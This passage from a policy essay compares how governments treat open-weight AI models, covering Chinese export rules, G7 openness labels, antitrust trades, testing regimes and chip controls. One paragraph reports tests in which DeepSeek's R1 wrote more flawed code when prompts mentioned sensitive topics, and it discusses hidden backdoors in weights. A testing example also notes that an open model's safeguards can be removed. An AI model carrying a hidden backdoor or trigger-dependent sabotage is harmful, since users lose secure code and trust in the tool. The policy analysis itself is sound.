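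| 12 months | 7.9 |

A hospital that uses its model to summarise notes might not care, but a government trying to defend its networks against newer models would have to find another supplier. That is still better than suddenly losing its current model.

The Chinese draft also favours access that leaves foreigners more dependent. Selling access to a restricted model through an API or an app would not count as a technology export, but installing the model on a foreign customer's machines would. According to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026), Indian firms that use DeepSeek and Qwen now face uncertainty about future releases and whether they can deploy them locally. The ministry has promised easier terms to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. If it keeps that promise, a country's access could depend partly on its diplomacy.

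Another article on Lawfare compares open weights to the subsidised telecom equipment that Chinese companies once sold abroad. Ethiopia took years to regain some bargaining power over its network, and had to bring in a second Chinese supplier. The comparison is useful for chips, cloud services and updates, which a country has to keep buying. It is weaker for the weights, since any competent firm can host a copy, whereas a telecom operator can't copy a base station.

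Having a model's weights doesn't remove all of the developer's influence. The Manhattan Institute cites tests by the security firm CrowdStrike in which DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when the request mentioned subjects such as Tibet. Nobody has found public evidence of a backdoor planted by the Chinese state, but one would be very hard to find among billions of weights. Users who also have the training data and code can investigate more thoroughly, and can continue developing the model if the developer stops. A country that wants independence therefore has more reason to care about full openness than one that mainly wants a cheap model.

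### The G7's shared language

Digital ministers from the G7, a group of large democracies that includes the United States and Japan, adopted a non-binding Vision on AI Openness in Paris on 29 May (G7, 2026). They said that openness makes AI cheaper, speeds up research, and supports growth and "strategic digital autonomy", and that governments should weigh these benefits against misuse, security flaws and supply-chain risks.

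Most of the document concerns words. The ministers want developers who call a model open to say which parts they have published and on what terms, and they propose four labels:

| Label | What the developer publishes |
|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Weights, code and all the training data, under an open source licence |
| Open Source AI | The same, but with a detailed description of any data it can't share |
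| Open Weights AI | Weights and the code to run them, under an open source licence |
| Weights Available AI | Weights and the code to run them, with restrictions on use |

Llama 2 would fall in the bottom row and Muse Glimmer in the row above. If governments adopted the labels, a company could no longer get credit for open source AI by publishing only a model's weights. The ministers set no level of risk at which a developer should stop publishing. At one point they attribute malicious use to AI that is "not fully open", which is an odd way to put it, because also publishing a dangerous model's training data wouldn't make the model harder to misuse.

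### Trading antitrust protection for open releases

The Manhattan Institute's plan would reserve an antitrust exemption for laboratories that publish open models on a schedule, so that start-ups can plan around the releases. American companies release open models when it suits them, and Chinese developers have been more dependable.

According to the plan itself, few models would be suitable. A release must be good enough to beat the Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish, and not so revealing that rivals can copy the laboratory's best work. Timing alone makes this difficult. The best Chinese open model is about three months behind the closed frontier, so an American laboratory that published its own models six months after launch would be about three months behind the Chinese one. If it published after two months, it would be ahead, but it would give up much of the period in which it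 earns back the cost of training.

Laboratories might also refuse to trade a flagship model for an antitrust exemption. American antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to break the law, so companies can already do some of what they want without an exemption. To be worth a flagship model, the exemption would have to cover much more than that, and the broader coverage would increase the risk of collusion.

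If a laboratory keeps its exemption when its model fails the safety tests, it can get the protection without ever publishing anything useful. If failing would end the exemption, the laboratory has a strong reason to look for a lenient tester. A better rule might require the laboratory to publish its best model that does pass, perhaps a smaller one or one trained on filtered data, though that model might be too weak to draw users away from Qwen.

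### Testing open and closed models alike

Amodei wants mandatory tests for powerful models whether or not their weights are public. Fairness seems to require this, but equal treatment can mean several things. Suppose regulators reject any model that lets an attacker succeed at a dangerous task more than 10% of the time. Without safeguards, attackers succeed 40% of the time with either of two models, one open and one closed. Each model has safeguards that block nine attempts in ten, which lowers the rate to 4%, but anyone can remove the open model's safeguards and bring its rate back to 40%.

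| What regulators measure | Closed model | Open model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model as released | 4% | 4% | Both pass |
| The model without safeguards | 40% | 40% | Both fail |
| What an attacker could actually get | 4% | 40% | Only the closed model passes |

The last measure is the most sensible, because it concerns real harm. But it could let a closed developer sell an ability that an open one could not publish. Supporters of open weights would see that as effectively a ban, and closed companies would profit from it. The pass mark should therefore depend on marginal risk, so that a model doesn't fail for offering what attackers can already download.

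Chinese developers might ignore such tests. Criminals would then still have Chinese weights, while honest American start-ups would have fewer domestic models to choose from. Regulators could require American cloud companies to host only models that have passed. This rule would give Chinese developers a commercial reason to have their models tested, but it wouldn't affect people who run the weights themselves.

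Critics of regulation also appeal to neutrality. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that neither open nor closed models are inherently better and that the government should not favour either. It warns that restricting open models could harm "innovation and liberty", partly because open models make it harder for a government to interfere with people's access to information. A neutral rule could apply the same tests to everyone or require no tests at all, so neutrality alone doesn't settle the disagreement between Cato and Amodei.

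### Controlling or banning weights

Export controls work best on things that haven't yet left the country. A government can require its own developers to get permission before they publish, as China has proposed. Once the weights are public, Khawam notes, export controls can help only at the right chokepoints.

American officials have mostly avoided controlling published weights. A January 2025 rule would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models but excluded open ones, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the government never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026. Extending such a rule to open weights would in effect forbid American developers to publish them, since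 developers can't keep foreigners from downloading a public file. Foreign users would then turn to Chinese models, or have nothing to turn to if Beijing imposed the same rule.

Opponents of controls on AI models often cite the American controls on encryption software in the 1990s. The Clinton administration relaxed those controls in 1996, after they had left foreign internet users less secure and hurt American companies, with little sign that they were working. The comparison applies to small models, which anyone can copy and run. It is less convincing for the largest models because, unlike encryption software, they can't run on just any computer.

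Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI* argues for restrictions, though it grants that Americans can inspect Chinese models and run them on their own hardware, so that no data goes to China. It considers this too little protection because the models are so complex. That is a fair reason to keep untested models out of power stations and defence systems. But a ban on foreign weights across the whole domestic economy would face Amodei's objection that law-abiding companies aren't the likely culprits. It would also raise those companies' costs and take away tools like the one Hugging Face used to investigate its break-in.

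Chips are a more promising point of control. The November rule on overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies requires a licence only for computing power above that of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. That is roughly twelve times the 64 chips that Mozilla lists for serving Kimi K3. The limit therefore does little to stop anyone from running a published model, but it makes the next one harder to train. It would slow the development of harmless models as well as dangerous ones.

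### Where each government's support stops

None of these governments treats openness as an end in itself. The 2024 Commerce Department report comes closest to favouring openness without a particular goal, but its reason was uncertainty about the effects.

| Policy | Stated purpose of openness | Where support stops | End, means or presumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Research, innovation, growth and transparency | The model poses systemic risk or the developer sells it | Means |
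| US Commerce Department report, 2024 | Keeping the benefits while officials gather evidence | Strong enough evidence of added risk | Presumption |
| US AI Action Plan, 2025 | Innovation, private use of data, research and American influence | No fixed point; developers choose whether to publish | Means |
| White House testing framework, 2026 | Unpublished; officials speak of innovation | Unknown | Probably a means |
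| Open-Source AI Leadership Act (a bill) | American leadership over China | The developer isn't American | Means |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | None; the rules concern safety | They give open models no special support | None of these |
| Chinese policy, including the 2026 draft | Wide use, industrial strength and diplomatic influence | A model threatens state security or may give away a technical lead | Means |
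| G7 Vision on AI Openness, 2026 | Growth, research, lower costs and autonomy | No fixed point; governments should weigh the risks | Means |
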